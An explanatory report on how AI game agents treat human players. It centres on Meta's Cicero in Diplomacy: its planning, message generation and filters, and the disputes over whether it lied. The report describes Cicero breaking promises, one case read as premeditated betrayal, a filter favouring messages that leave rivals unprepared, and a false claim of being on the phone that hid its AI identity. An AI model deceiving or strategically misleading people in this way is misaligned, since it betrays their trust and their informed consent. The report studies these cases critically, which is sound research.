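# How AI agents treat human players in persistent multiplayer environments

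## Which AI agents share games with people, and what counts as treating a player badly?

AI agents in multiplayer games are programs that observe a game and choose their own actions or messages to pursue a goal. People race against them, negotiate with them, fight beside them, buy from them, and sometimes mistake them for other people. "Bot" is a broader term for any automated participant, including a simple script that doesn't learn. Many AI agents operate in persistent environments, which are game worlds or player communities that continue between sessions, so property, reputation and damage last.

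Whether an AI agent treats people well depends partly on its design, because designers have to specify decent conduct differently for each kind of agent. It also depends on the game, since theft that is good play in one can be a punishable offence in another.

### How the agents work

The simplest bots follow a script in which a programmer has set out what the bot does in each situation. The script is often a behaviour tree, a branching series of checks (such as whether an enemy is close or the bot's health is low) that leads to an action. When such a bot treats a player well or badly, this is because the programmer wrote it that way or didn't anticipate the situation.

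An agent that learns by reinforcement learning gets no such instructions. It tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes the actions that led to higher total scores more likely. Over a huge number of games, often against copies of itself, an agent can learn to play extremely well. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached Grandmaster level in 2019 (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026, *From Atari to EVE Online*). Other players matter in training only through their effect on the score. If pushing a rival off the track gains a place and carries no penalty, training will tend to favour it, so the designers of the racing agent GT Sophy had to teach it etiquette as well as speed.

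A language model is trained on text and produces messages or commands in words. As Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the model processes all the text so far and scores each possible next fragment. A selection rule then picks either the highest-scoring fragment or a random one, weighted by score. The fragment is added to the text, and the process repeats. To make a language model play a game, developers describe the game to it in words and pass its written commands back to the game. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ASIWorld*, using a multiplayer survival world where models could issue single actions or write small programs that kept running between calls to the model.

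Generating text takes time, though, and most games keep running in the meantime. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) reports a test on six types of game. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat a faster decision model in five of the six when the game paused for each response. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.51 on a 100-point progress scale, and the faster model averaged 13.51. Developers therefore often split the work between a language model and other components. In PUBG Ally, an AI teammate in a commercial shooter, a language model makes the high-level choices and a faster control layer handles movement and combat. Cicero, Meta's agent for the negotiation board game Diplomacy, has a strategic planner that picks moves and a language model that writes messages to go with them.

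In the user study in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against a behaviour tree, a reinforcement-learning agent, and a language model that directed learned controllers. Nine found the language-model combination the most human-like, five chose the reinforcement-learning agent, and one chose the behaviour tree. The sample was small, and none of the agents scored above neutral for human-likeness. Other projects aim for large numbers of agents. According to Miranda (2026), in *Esta versión de World of Warcraft no tiene humanos*, a fan filled a private World of Warcraft server with 1,800 bots that act and chat like human players.

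### What a player can fairly expect

An AI opponent is meant to beat the player, so the player can expect it to play hard and, in many games, to bluff. But the player has not agreed to face an opponent that plays by different rules, such as one that can see cards hidden from everyone else.

An AI teammate owes a player more than an opponent does. In *Dishonest opponents*, the game designer Koster gives the example of a pass in a team sport, which a player makes trusting that the receiver will be where they practised. An AI teammate that says it will cover the door invites the same trust, and the player can fairly expect it to do so or warn them that it won't.

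Non-player characters (NPCs), which the game itself supplies, are harder to judge because they may lie to the player as part of the story. A player can reasonably complain when an NPC manipulates the person playing rather than the character they play. *AI Native Games* (2026), a survey of games built around generative models, raises a similar concern when it calls for adaptations that players can follow without feeling manipulated.

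Other agents, such as a program gathering timber on a shared server, aren't there to interact with players. People can expect such an agent to keep out of their way and leave their things alone, roughly as they would expect of a stranger.

Some agents serve their operator's business by filling seats in paid games or harvesting goods that the operator sells for money. The human player is then a customer or a source of income. The mobile-games company Papaya, for example, placed bots in its cash tournaments. People who stake money can fairly expect to know whom they are playing and whether the operator controls their opponent. A companion that a studio supplies to keep people subscribing is both a teammate and a sales tool, and its friendly messages may serve either purpose.

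### What persistence changes

In EVE Online, a space game that opened in 2003, thousands of players share one universe, which their trade, alliances and wars have shaped continuously for more than twenty years. ASIWorld, a smaller persistent world built by Lin and colleagues, carries over inventory, equipment, buildings, hunger and fatigue, so materials that a character uses up today limit what it can make tomorrow. A complete shelter there has 37 components, and a character can fit a lock to the door to guard against theft. The study illustrates what a person could lose in such a world, but it provides no evidence of how agents treat people, because all its participants were AI agents or NPCs.

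Players in persistent worlds also have a reputation to protect. Koster argues that trust among people comes from repeated interaction that goes well. He notes that someone eventually wins at Diplomacy, however much they lied, and is then treated coldly. Carter, Gibbs and Arnold, in *The Demarcation Problem in Multiplayer Games*, cite T. L. Taylor's research on the online game EverQuest, where advanced play required so much cooperation that persistent bad behaviour had serious consequences for the player. It is doubtful how far reputation restrains an AI agent. It can do so only if the agent keeps some memory of whom it has met and its reward function or instructions give weight to future meetings. An operator may also be able to escape a bad reputation by opening a new account.

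Much of the evidence on how agents treat people comes from single matches played inside lasting communities. Cicero played in an online Diplomacy league whose members could meet again, but each game started with a new board. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games between Cicero and humans, also as separate matches, with more than 200 hours of human play. Such games can show whether an agent kept a promise on a given turn, but they show much less about what happens when a player it harmed has to share a world with it for a year.

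Research on agents in full persistent worlds is at an earlier stage. Luo and colleagues find that evaluation is most standardised for bounded play. Google DeepMind's work with the studio behind EVE Online begins on an offline copy of the game. Moufarek and Bolton write that the partners would consider adding agents to the live game only once the capabilities are mature.

### Five kinds of mistreatment

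Deception means making another player believe something false for one's own gain. For example, an agent in a strategy game might tell its neighbour that an attack is coming from the east, then invade from the west after the neighbour sends its troops east.

A broken commitment, where the agent says it will take an action and then doesn't, is simpler to detect. Wongkamjan and colleagues look for these in Diplomacy by comparing what a player agreed to in messages, including proposals it accepted from others, with the orders it finally submitted. In their example, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then attacks England in Norway. They also count it as deception if Germany instead moves to Denmark to hold off France and tells no one, because England may have planned around the agreement. This stretches the word "deception", since Germany gains nothing from England's mistake, and they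 acknowledge that a broken commitment can be an honest error.

Exploitation is gaining at another player's expense through a weakness, a loophole or information that player lacks. An agent that buys a rare sword for a few coins from a newcomer who has never seen the price list is exploiting that newcomer. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026), which describes a system that builds game scenarios to draw particular behaviours out of language models, defines exploitation more narrowly, focusing on loopholes and on gaps between the stated rules and the ones the game enforces. The wider definition matters more for people, who have weaknesses of their own. *Honour Among Thieves*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, imagines a rich man who announces that he will get drunk at the poker table and play until his money is gone. The essay argues that taking his money is wrong, even though every bet is legal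 and most players think his free choice to drink makes it acceptable, because a drunk man can no longer consent to each new hand.

Griefing is spoiling the game for others by destroying, obstructing or harassing. An agent that burns down a stranger's house and blocks the doorway so the owner can't get out is clearly griefing. *Challenges of Securing Massively Multiplayer Online Games* (2023) lists related offences: ganking (killing the same player repeatedly), kill stealing (landing the last blow on someone else's monster to take the reward) and ninja looting (taking more than one's share after a group fight). It isn't always clear what counts as an offence, because customs differ from game to game. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (2014) reports that even griefers may not recognise what they did as griefing.

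The remaining category is norm violations, where an agent breaches a standard of conduct that players expect of each other, whether or not the rules state it. Carter and colleagues distinguish coded rules, which the software enforces by making an act impossible; formal rules, which the developer writes down and punishes people for breaking; and informal rules, which players work out among themselves. A human, David Myers, committed the best-known breach of an informal rule while playing City of Heroes as a character called Twixt. He strictly followed the official aims of a combat zone, teleporting opponents next to computer-controlled drones that vaporised them at once. He broke no written rule and the moderators never punished him, but other players abused him, shut him out and threatened him with violence outside the game.

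An agent that follows its written objectives without knowing local custom is liable to behave like Twixt by default. Custom varies widely between games. World of Warcraft has formal rules against stealing, while EVE Online's developers accept scams and theft as long as nobody uses a technical exploit.

### Lies inside the game and lies about it

If a game permits deception, an agent that bluffs a rival has done nothing wrong. People who play poker or Diplomacy know that others will mislead them and that they can do the same. According to Koster, players trust that deception will occur only in the way the rules dictate.

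Players accept deception in games only within limits. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine describes a poker player, Mountain Mike, who held four twos and had just matched his opponent's final bet. The opponent shouted that he had four aces. Mike threw his cards away face down, which forfeited the hand, and the opponent turned over a seven and a six. The casino's rules allowed this, but the players understood that bluffing ended once Mike matched the bet. The essay compares the shout to a punch between rounds in boxing. Some games depend on honest reporting from the start. Battleship, for example, stops working if a player denies a hit.

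A lie about the game itself goes further than a bluff, because it concerns the terms on which people agreed to play: who the other players are, whether the match is fair, and whether an opponent has information that nobody else can get. Agreeing to be bluffed by a stranger at poker doesn't mean agreeing to play the house's own software under a stranger's name. Concealing which players are AIs can be legitimate if the organisers announce it beforehand. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked their players to mark which opponents they thought were AIs, so identity was an open question that everyone could try to answer.

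### Where intent comes in

The definition of deception is hard to apply because the words "in order to" require intent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarises the standard philosophical view that someone who misleads by accident has not deceived. Griefing usually implies intent as well. Cascio lists blocking passages and ramming vehicles among its forms, but grants that many such things happen by accident and holds that "griefing is all about intent". Motive also separates griefing from greedy play, in which a person takes everything because they want to win. By contrast, an agent can break a commitment or violate a norm without intending to.

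Researchers have tried to define intent without looking inside an agent's mind. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a test from Ward and colleagues. Suppose an agent tells a rival that the north gate is unguarded, and the rival goes north. The agent intended this if some other course, such as staying silent, would have suited it just as well had the rival been certain to go north anyway, because drawing the rival north was then the reason for the message. *AI Deception* (2025) leaves out intent and considers only whether the signal led the receiver to a false belief and to an action that benefits the system.

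The test from Ward and colleagues is clear in theory but hard to apply to a language model. Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and hides the fact, although nothing in the mechanism favours hiding. In a second example, closer to a game, someone asks a model to choose a secret number and, several turns later, to reveal it. The answer "7" does not prove that the model had chosen 7 earlier, because the model produces it only after processing the new question. By the same reasoning, an agent that promises to guard a gate and then wanders off may never have planned either to stay or to leave. Plans are easier to study in Cicero, because researchers can log the moves it planned when it wrote a message.

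A game's logs can record harm without establishing what the agent intended. If raiders come through the unguarded gate, the logs can show the agent's promise, its absence and what the owner lost. Shkolnikov, who is strict about claims of deceit, accepts that harm does not require deceit and points out that old poker-playing computers also harmed gamblers. Developers still need to know what the agent was doing and why when they try to repair it, because a misread map and a learned habit of swindling need different fixes.

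Gu and colleagues offer a practical way to separate the questions, though they developed it in games where the opponents were also programs. They score separately whether a model attempted a behaviour, whether it carried the behaviour out, and whether the behaviour had its intended effect. To do this, they use automatic checks of the game state and a second model that judges the transcript. A swindle that the victim sees through counts as an unsuccessful attempt. An agent that floods a neighbour's farm while digging a canal may not have been trying to harm anyone, so the neighbour's losses need to be recorded separately.

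## How was Cicero designed to be honest with other Diplomacy players?

Meta announced Cicero, its Diplomacy agent, in 2022. Diplomacy permits lying, but Cicero's designers tried to make it honest by having it base each message on the moves it was planning at that moment. Cicero could still withhold its plans or change them later.

### The rules of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in 1901 and compete for 34 regions called supply centres. A player who holds 18 wins outright. Each spring and autumn, the players negotiate in private, one-to-one conversations, then submit their orders simultaneously. According to Meta AI's project page for Cicero, no agreement is binding, so players can misrepresent their plans and double-deal.

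Players need each other because a unit can support another unit's move, even if that unit belongs to a different player. Two equally strong armies that try to enter the same region block each other, but an army with support can push out a defender without it. A player who relies on a neighbour's promise of support learns whether the neighbour meant it only when the orders are revealed.

Outright wins are rare. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero's games stopped at the end of the game year 1908. Each player then scored in proportion to the square of their number of supply centres, so ten centres earned four times as much as five. The seven players' scores add up to 1, so the average is 1/7, or about 0.143. Cicero's planner values every move on this scale.

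### Predicting the other players

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by the same team (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues), is the main account of the system. Cicero first predicts what each player will do. It uses an imitation model, trained on human games from the website webDiplomacy, to estimate how likely a person would be to choose each action given the board and the conversation so far. An action is a player's full set of orders for the turn.

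An agent that only imitated people would be easy to fool. Meta AI (2022) gives the example of a player who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In human games, such messages usually follow a real agreement, so the agent might leave Paris even though it had agreed to nothing. Brown and colleagues show the same weakness in an imitation model playing England, which initially gave landing an army in Norway a probability of about 94%. After Russia thanked England for agreeing to land the army in Belgium, though England had never agreed to this, the probability of Belgium rose to 85%.

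Cicero's planner corrects for this by also considering what each player stands to gain. It assumes that a player chooses a policy π, meaning a probability for each possible action, that maximises:

U(π) = u(π) − λ · D_KL(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the expected value of policy π, given what the other players are likely to do, and τ is the human-like policy from the imitation model. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ and equals zero when they match. λ sets how strongly the formula penalizes departures from human-like play.

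The planner works towards a solution over many rounds. In each round, it gives an action a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's average expected value so far. Suppose two actions are equally human-like (they have the same τ), but one is worth 0.01 more. With λ at 0.3, the better action is only 3% more likely. With λ at 0.001, it is about 22,000 times more likely. Cicero can't determine whether another player will mostly follow human habits or mostly maximize expected value, so the planner draws on six values of λ across this range and scales them up or down with the uncertainty of the position.

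If another player would do better to break a promise, Cicero gives that promise less weight when predicting their moves. It has no separate lie detector during play.

### Choosing a move

Cicero then chooses its own action, a, by maximising:

u(a) + λ · ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003

Because τ depends on the conversation, the second term pulls Cicero towards moves that fit what it has said. If Cicero has told France that it will support a French attack on Belgium, the imitation model rates that support as likely, and other moves lose points.

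The penalty for departing from a promised action is small. Suppose the imitation model predicts that Cicero is ten times as likely to support France, as it promised, as to seize Belgium. The penalty for seizing Belgium is then 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007, which is roughly 5% of an average player's share of the score. If the predicted value of seizing Belgium is 0.01 higher than that of supporting France, Cicero seizes Belgium. Even for an action a hundred times less likely than the promised one, the penalty is only about 0.014. Brown and colleagues say the penalty makes Cicero prefer consistency when several actions have similar predicted values, so it works much like a tie-breaker.

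The planner's shortlist of moves may also exclude very unexpected betrayals. The planner considers at most 35 actions for each player, the ones that the imitation model rates most likely out of a pool of 60.

A move can also fit the conversation and still break a promise. The imitation model learned what people did after talking, and some of them had lied. If people often made a certain promise and then attacked, the attack would still score as fairly consistent with the conversation.

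The planner also does not account for the lasting damage of a broken promise. Its value model, trained through self-play without messages, takes the board and recent orders as input but not the dialogue, so it gives a position the same value whether Cicero reached it by keeping its word or by breaking it. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its dialogue might affect relationships over the course of a game.

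### Writing a message from the plan

Cicero passes its plan to a language model as an "intent", which consists of the action Cicero plans to play and an action for the player it is talking to. For the other player's action, Cicero selects the one that is best for Cicero from those the player seems likely to choose. An action can seem likely because it would benefit the other player or because the conversation points towards it, so a proposal from Cicero isn't necessarily good advice.

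The 2.7-billion-parameter language model writes a message that fits the intent, the board and the conversation. For example, if Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

To train this model, the designers needed human messages paired with the intentions behind them. The webDiplomacy data contained nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games, but it recorded only what players wrote and their final orders. Suppose someone wrote "I'll support you into Belgium" and then attacked Belgium. If the designers had used the final orders as the intentions, they would have paired that message with the attack and taught the model to write friendly promises whenever Cicero was planning an attack.

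Cicero's developers trained a second model on a "truthful" subset of the games to work out which orders each message described. To create the subset, they estimated how likely a player would be to open the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns where this was most likely. Lies that players seldom complain about probably stayed in the subset.

The labelling model also saw each conversation only up to the message it was labelling. The designers added lines in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders, so that the model would predict orders as if the talks had ended in agreement.

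The inferred orders matched the content of the message 97% of the time on a test set of 194 messages that the team labelled by hand. Other improvements had already raised the score from 77% to 93%, and the truthful subset added the last four points, or about eight messages. The test compared the labels with what people wrote and did not measure whether Cicero's own messages were honest.

During play, the planner supplies the intent, and Cicero's part of it is the action it actually plans to take that turn. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty" and helps it coordinate, but risks giving useful information to an enemy. It also sometimes left the language model with few relevant training examples, because people planning an attack rarely say so.

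Two expert players rated messages written for 126 game situations. Before any filtering, they judged 92.86% of Cicero's messages (117 of 126) consistent with its plan. A version without intents scored 83.33%, and one without intents or information about the board scored 76.19%. Even the weakest version scored well, probably because a vague message can't contradict much. The raters didn't know which version had written each message, but they had co-authored the research and chosen situations they found interesting, so the rates may differ in ordinary play.

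The link between Cicero's messages and its plans was weaker for promises about later turns. The planner worked out only the current turn's action, and an imitation model predicted what a person would do in later turns. When Cicero offered help for next year, the offer reflected typical human play, and Cicero had not calculated whether it would gain from keeping it.

A message can also match the plan but leave out the part that matters most to its recipient. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing England, plans to land an army in Norway and move into the Barents Sea against Russia. Cicero tells Germany about both moves, but only asks Russia whether it would mind an English army in Norway. The message to Russia contains no false statement, but it omits the move into the Barents Sea.

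### Filtering the messages

Cicero generates several candidate messages and runs them through a series of filters. The first is a set of 16 classifiers for detecting nonsense. The designers trained them on real messages that had been corrupted, for example by swapping one place name for another, and on faulty messages written by weaker models. The classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a set of 362 messages labelled by experts. During Cicero's tournament games, they rejected about 53% of the language model's messages.

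Some mistakes still got through. In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and later said it was "not a fan" of that move. Italy replied that Cicero had suggested it.

Another filter checks for messages that contradict Cicero's plan. It estimates how likely the planned action would seem to someone reading the conversation, with and without the new message. The filter rejects the message if it makes the action seem clearly less likely. For example, if Cicero plans to attack Norway, the filter should reject a promise to leave Norway alone.

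Experts reviewed 1,013 messages written by an early version of Cicero and marked only 20 as contradicting the plan. The filter caught 13 of those 20, a reported recall of 65%. The team also used the 1,013 messages to set the filter's threshold, which tends to inflate the result. The filter let through the other 7 contradictory messages and about 750 sound ones, so roughly 1% of the messages that passed contradicted the plan. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game, so at that rate about one per game would contradict the plan. The final version may have done better because it also had other filters.

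A third filter protects Cicero's interests. For each of eight candidate messages, it predicts how the recipient would respond and calculates the expected score of Cicero's planned action given that response. If the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero discards the bottom three and picks at random from the rest. The designers set the thresholds so that this would happen about 15% of the time. In a test on 127 scenarios, experts who had a preference chose the accepted message over the rejected one 62% of the time.

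Brown and colleagues compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where a player shouldn't announce that they are about to play rock. If Cicero is about to invade Norway, a message admitting this would prompt the defender to bring in support, so it scores badly and Cicero is likely to drop it. A question about another part of the map may score better.

When Cicero plans an attack, the consistency filter removes messages that make the attack look less likely, while the value filter favours messages that leave the victim unprepared. Messages that don't mention the attack, or that change the subject, can satisfy both. No filter checks whether the other player correctly understands what is about to happen.

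Cicero also has a filter for toxic language, built from lists of offensive words and phrases. Ordinary toxicity detectors didn't work because "Let's attack France" is a normal thing to write in Diplomacy. The filter caught only three or four of about 1,300 unfiltered messages. Another list of roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game", was meant to stop the model from inventing details about its personal life or past games, which it had learned to do from human chat.

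### When the plan changes

Cicero recalculates its intents every time it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest one at the end of the turn. In one example, Cicero, as France, plans to end a fight with England and offers to do so. If England accepts, Cicero withdraws its fleet as agreed. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and changes its plan, using the fleet to attack first.

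The arrangement is harder on a player who isn't involved when Cicero changes its plans. Suppose Cicero promises to support England, then gets a better offer from Germany and changes its orders. England still believes the promise, and Brown and colleagues describe no component that would send a correction. Cicero ends up breaking the promise, even though it was true when made.

The hardware made this more likely. Cicero played "blitz" games with five minutes of negotiation per turn, and it took 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message. So that Cicero could keep up, the team ran the conversation with each player on a separate machine, which restarted its work only when that player wrote. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that messages could lag slightly behind Cicero's other conversations.

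The designers did not regard such changes as lying. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in December 2022, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its mind and not follow through, but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, a champion Diplomacy player on the team, added that Cicero only "lied" by accident.

Critics replied that this standard is too weak. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* notes that Cicero could state a plan, change it seconds later and keep talking without mentioning the change. It also quotes the writer Gwern, who argues that a system made of honest parts can still behave deceptively as a whole. A system that picks whichever plan scores best may come to favour sincere promises that it will later profit from breaking. *We need to talk about Cicero* calls the match between message and plan "acutely fickle". Wongkamjan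 and colleagues ran further games that tested this.

### Why Meta chose honesty, and how Cicero did

Goff told Vice that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie, and that the language model had to overcome all the lying in its training data. He said Cicero did well even when it openly told players that it was attacking them, because they then believed it when it said it wouldn't. He also said that Cicero "learned on its own" not to volunteer information, but that can't be the full explanation, since the designers built the value filter to keep it from doing so.

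Adam Lerer, another member of the team, gave a more technical reason, which *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes. He said the team abandoned deception because Cicero was bad at estimating how much a particular lie would hurt its chances of cooperating later. This fits the design, in which the value model never receives the messages. An agent that can't estimate the harm from a lie will probably lie too often, so a general rule against lying may serve it better than deciding case by case.

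Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Meta did not tell these people during play that they were facing an AI. Cicero sent 5,277 messages. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It came second among the 19 participants who had played at least five games.

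Talking to people changed how Cicero played. Brown and colleagues counted how often Cicero and another player successfully coordinated a supported move. This happened 2.6 times per game, compared with about 2.1 for the orders Cicero would have given before any conversation. Human players coordinated more often, at 3.5 times per game.

Cicero beat most of its human opponents in the league, but it never played there without its honesty measures, so the results don't show how much they helped. The team removed the intents and all the filters only in simulated games, where the other six players were also programs. Without them, Cicero's score rose from 32.0% to 35.5% against six imitation agents and barely changed against six copies of Cicero. Brown and colleagues caution against reading much into this, because the imitation agents were friendlier to anyone who sent them a lot of messages, almost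 regardless of what the messages said. People are unlikely to be won over so easily.

Making the messages follow a plan also made Cicero easier to control. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown, one of Cicero's lead researchers, recalled that many people in AI safety had liked the system for this reason. More recent research on Diplomacy often uses general-purpose language models, which developers can steer with written instructions. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites work in which changing the prompt alone made a model negotiate adversarially instead of cooperatively.

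An operator can use this kind of control for any goal. In a statement on manipulation, Brown and the rest of the Cicero team warn that a conversational agent may learn to nudge people towards a particular objective. They argue that in Diplomacy, any manipulation through the intents affects only plans in a board game, but someone could use the same technique to teach a person a new skill or to cheat them out of money. They call for more research on detecting machine-written text and on requiring bots to identify themselves before anyone uses the technology in the real world. Meta released Cicero's code when it announced the agent.

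## Did Diplomacy agents keep their word to human players?

Cicero broke some of its promises to people, and in a few cases it then took advantage of a player who had believed it. Its designers and their critics disagree about whether this counts as lying. When researchers measured broken promises in two dozen later games, Cicero broke its word in a smaller share of its messages than the human players did.

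### What Meta and its critics said

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", though it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, a member of the team, making the stronger claim that Cicero was designed to "never intentionally backstab", though he added that it sometimes changed its mind.

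Peter Park and colleagues read the transcripts of Cicero's games and reached a very different view in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, a 2023 preprint that the journal Patterns published in May 2024. They call Cicero "an expert liar". They argue that an honest player must mean a commitment when making it and then keep it, and they accuse Cicero of failing on both counts.

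Meta did not contest the claim about Cicero's deceptions, according to *AI is already deceiving us, experts warn*, an AFP report carried by the Inquirer. The company replied only that Cicero was "purely a research project" and that its models were trained solely to play Diplomacy.

### Four disputed cases

A false promise in Cicero's transcripts could have arisen in three ways. Cicero may already have been planning to break the promise when it made it. It may have made a promise that matched its plan, then changed the plan without telling anyone. Or the language model may have written a promise that didn't fit the plan, and the filters missed it.

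In the most serious case, Cicero was playing France. It asked Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Finally, it told Germany to go ahead and mentioned that England thought it had Cicero's support. Park and colleagues say in *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, an article for The Conversation, that Germany and England were both human players.

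Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero made its promise to England only after planning the attack with Germany. *We need to talk about Cicero* concedes that a change of mind is technically possible. Cicero recalculated its plan with every message, so each message could have matched the plan when it was sent. The essay still calls this reading absurd, and argues for judging Cicero by whether its words and moves together looked deceptive and hurt another player.

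The promise to England may also have been a language error that contradicted Cicero's plan, in which case the later message to Germany accurately described England's mistake. Cicero's value filter could even have favoured the faulty promise, since it would leave England unprepared. The promise would then have had much the same effect as a deliberate lie, although no part of the system was intended to deceive. The transcript can't settle the matter because it contains only the messages and the moves played, not the moves Cicero was planning when it wrote to England.

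In the same game, Cicero agreed with England that both would keep troops out of an area, but soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Cicero finished the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues class the proposal as a betrayal but don't claim that Cicero had planned it in advance. An unannounced change of plan explains it well. *We need to talk about Cicero* cites a commenter's more sceptical idea that when Cicero offers to keep a region demilitarised, it may only be repeating what winning players tend to write in that position. That probably goes too far, because Meta's expert raters found that most of Cicero's messages matched its plans.

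In the third case, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia, a human player, despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then turn on Austria. The reply is weak evidence of the real reason, because Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited control over how Cicero explained its actions. The language model may simply have written the kind of excuse people give after a betrayal. Cicero could still have changed its plan for the reason it gave, since its planner did respond to predicted attacks by attacking first.

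In the last case, Cicero's infrastructure failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, Cicero said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie that may have earned Cicero trust by making it seem human. The statement was false, but the best explanation is a language error, since Cicero's language model was prone to inventing personal details. The player was still misinformed about whether Cicero was a person, which is more basic than being misinformed about its military plans.

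Some of the disagreement is about what counts as dishonesty. *We need to talk about Cicero* objects that Park and colleagues would count any abandoned promise as dishonest, even when the other side gets fair warning. It compares two prospective flatmates. One secretly signs for another flat while pretending to look for a shared one. The other agrees to share but pulls out after getting a dream job in another town. The essay considers only the first deceptive. It adds that Cicero never gave warning when it changed its plans, so the distinction is a weaker defence of Cicero than of a person who does give warning.

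The league's format may also have encouraged betrayal. *On the Diplomacy AI* points out that many people didn't plan for the fixed end in 1908 until late in the game. A player betrayed just before the end has no time to retaliate, so a program that plans around the score can gain by attacking an ally then.

### Measuring promises in two dozen games

Park and colleagues picked out examples but did not measure how often Cicero broke its word. Wongkamjan and colleagues designed their 24 games to measure this. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. Across all the games, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. Games typically ran for 14 movement turns of ten minutes each. Unlike Meta's league opponents, these players knew in advance that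 they would face an AI.

Before each round of negotiation, people entered the moves they planned to make, and the researchers logged the moves Cicero's planner had chosen. People then labelled every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. The games produced 27,665 messages, of which Cicero sent 20,270. People marked 318 of the messages they sent as lies and 1,167 of the messages they received as suspected lies.

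To compare players' messages with their moves, the researchers trained a program to translate the messages into abstract meaning representation, a formal notation that records who intends to do what. The translations scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with human annotations, so the program misread many messages.

Suppose player i tells player j that it will take action m, and F_i is the set of orders that i finally submits. Player i has broken a commitment if m is missing from F_i:

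BC = 1 if m ∉ F_i, and 0 otherwise

For persuasion, m is an action that i suggests to j, and I_j is the set of moves that j planned before the talks:

Per = 1 if m ∈ F_j and m ∉ I_j, and 0 otherwise

Here, player i counts as having persuaded player j if j makes a move that i suggested and j hadn't originally planned. For example, if Germany plans to enter the North Sea but goes to Sweden after England suggests it, England gets the credit. England would get the credit even if Germany changed its mind because of something Russia said.

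The results were as follows. The last column gives the share of persuasion attempts that succeeded.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Persuasion success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.22% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.54% | 21.1% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | 7.0% |

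Cicero broke its word to people about half as often, per message, as people did to each other. Much of the gap arises because Cicero sent more messages, about 205 per seat in each game compared with 107 for a person, and many messages contain no promise. Counted per seat, Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per game, compared with about 1.4 for a person.

The counts are also rough. Experts reviewed a sample of 4,792 messages and agreed with 20 of the 39 that the detector had flagged, a precision of 0.51. They found another 8 that it had missed, which gives a recall of 0.71. In one false alarm, Italy promised to retreat from Serbia to Budapest if an attack forced it out, and the detector recorded this as a promise to move to Serbia.

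The detector recognises only promises about particular moves. It missed a case in which a human playing Italy deceived Cicero, playing Turkey, by agreeing to an alliance. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that people often lie about relationships, so the figures for human deception may be too low. The measure also gives every broken promise the same weight, whether it did the other player no harm or lost them the game.

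Persuasion was easier to detect, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. Cicero and people both tried to persuade others in around 8% of messages, but people were about twice as successful at persuading other people.

### Why Cicero couldn't label its own lies

When a person marks a message as a lie, they report that they believed it was false when they sent it, which only they know. Cicero could not provide an equivalent report. If someone had asked whether a message was a lie, its language model would have produced a plausible answer, as it did when a player asked where it had been.

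Cicero's logged plans can't replace a self-report either. They can show that a message contradicted the planned moves, but not why Cicero sent it. A promise that matched the plan at the time looks honest in the logs even if Cicero dropped the plan a few seconds later, so the logs can't resolve the argument over changed plans. The comparison between Cicero and humans therefore relies on broken commitments, which researchers can define the same way for both.

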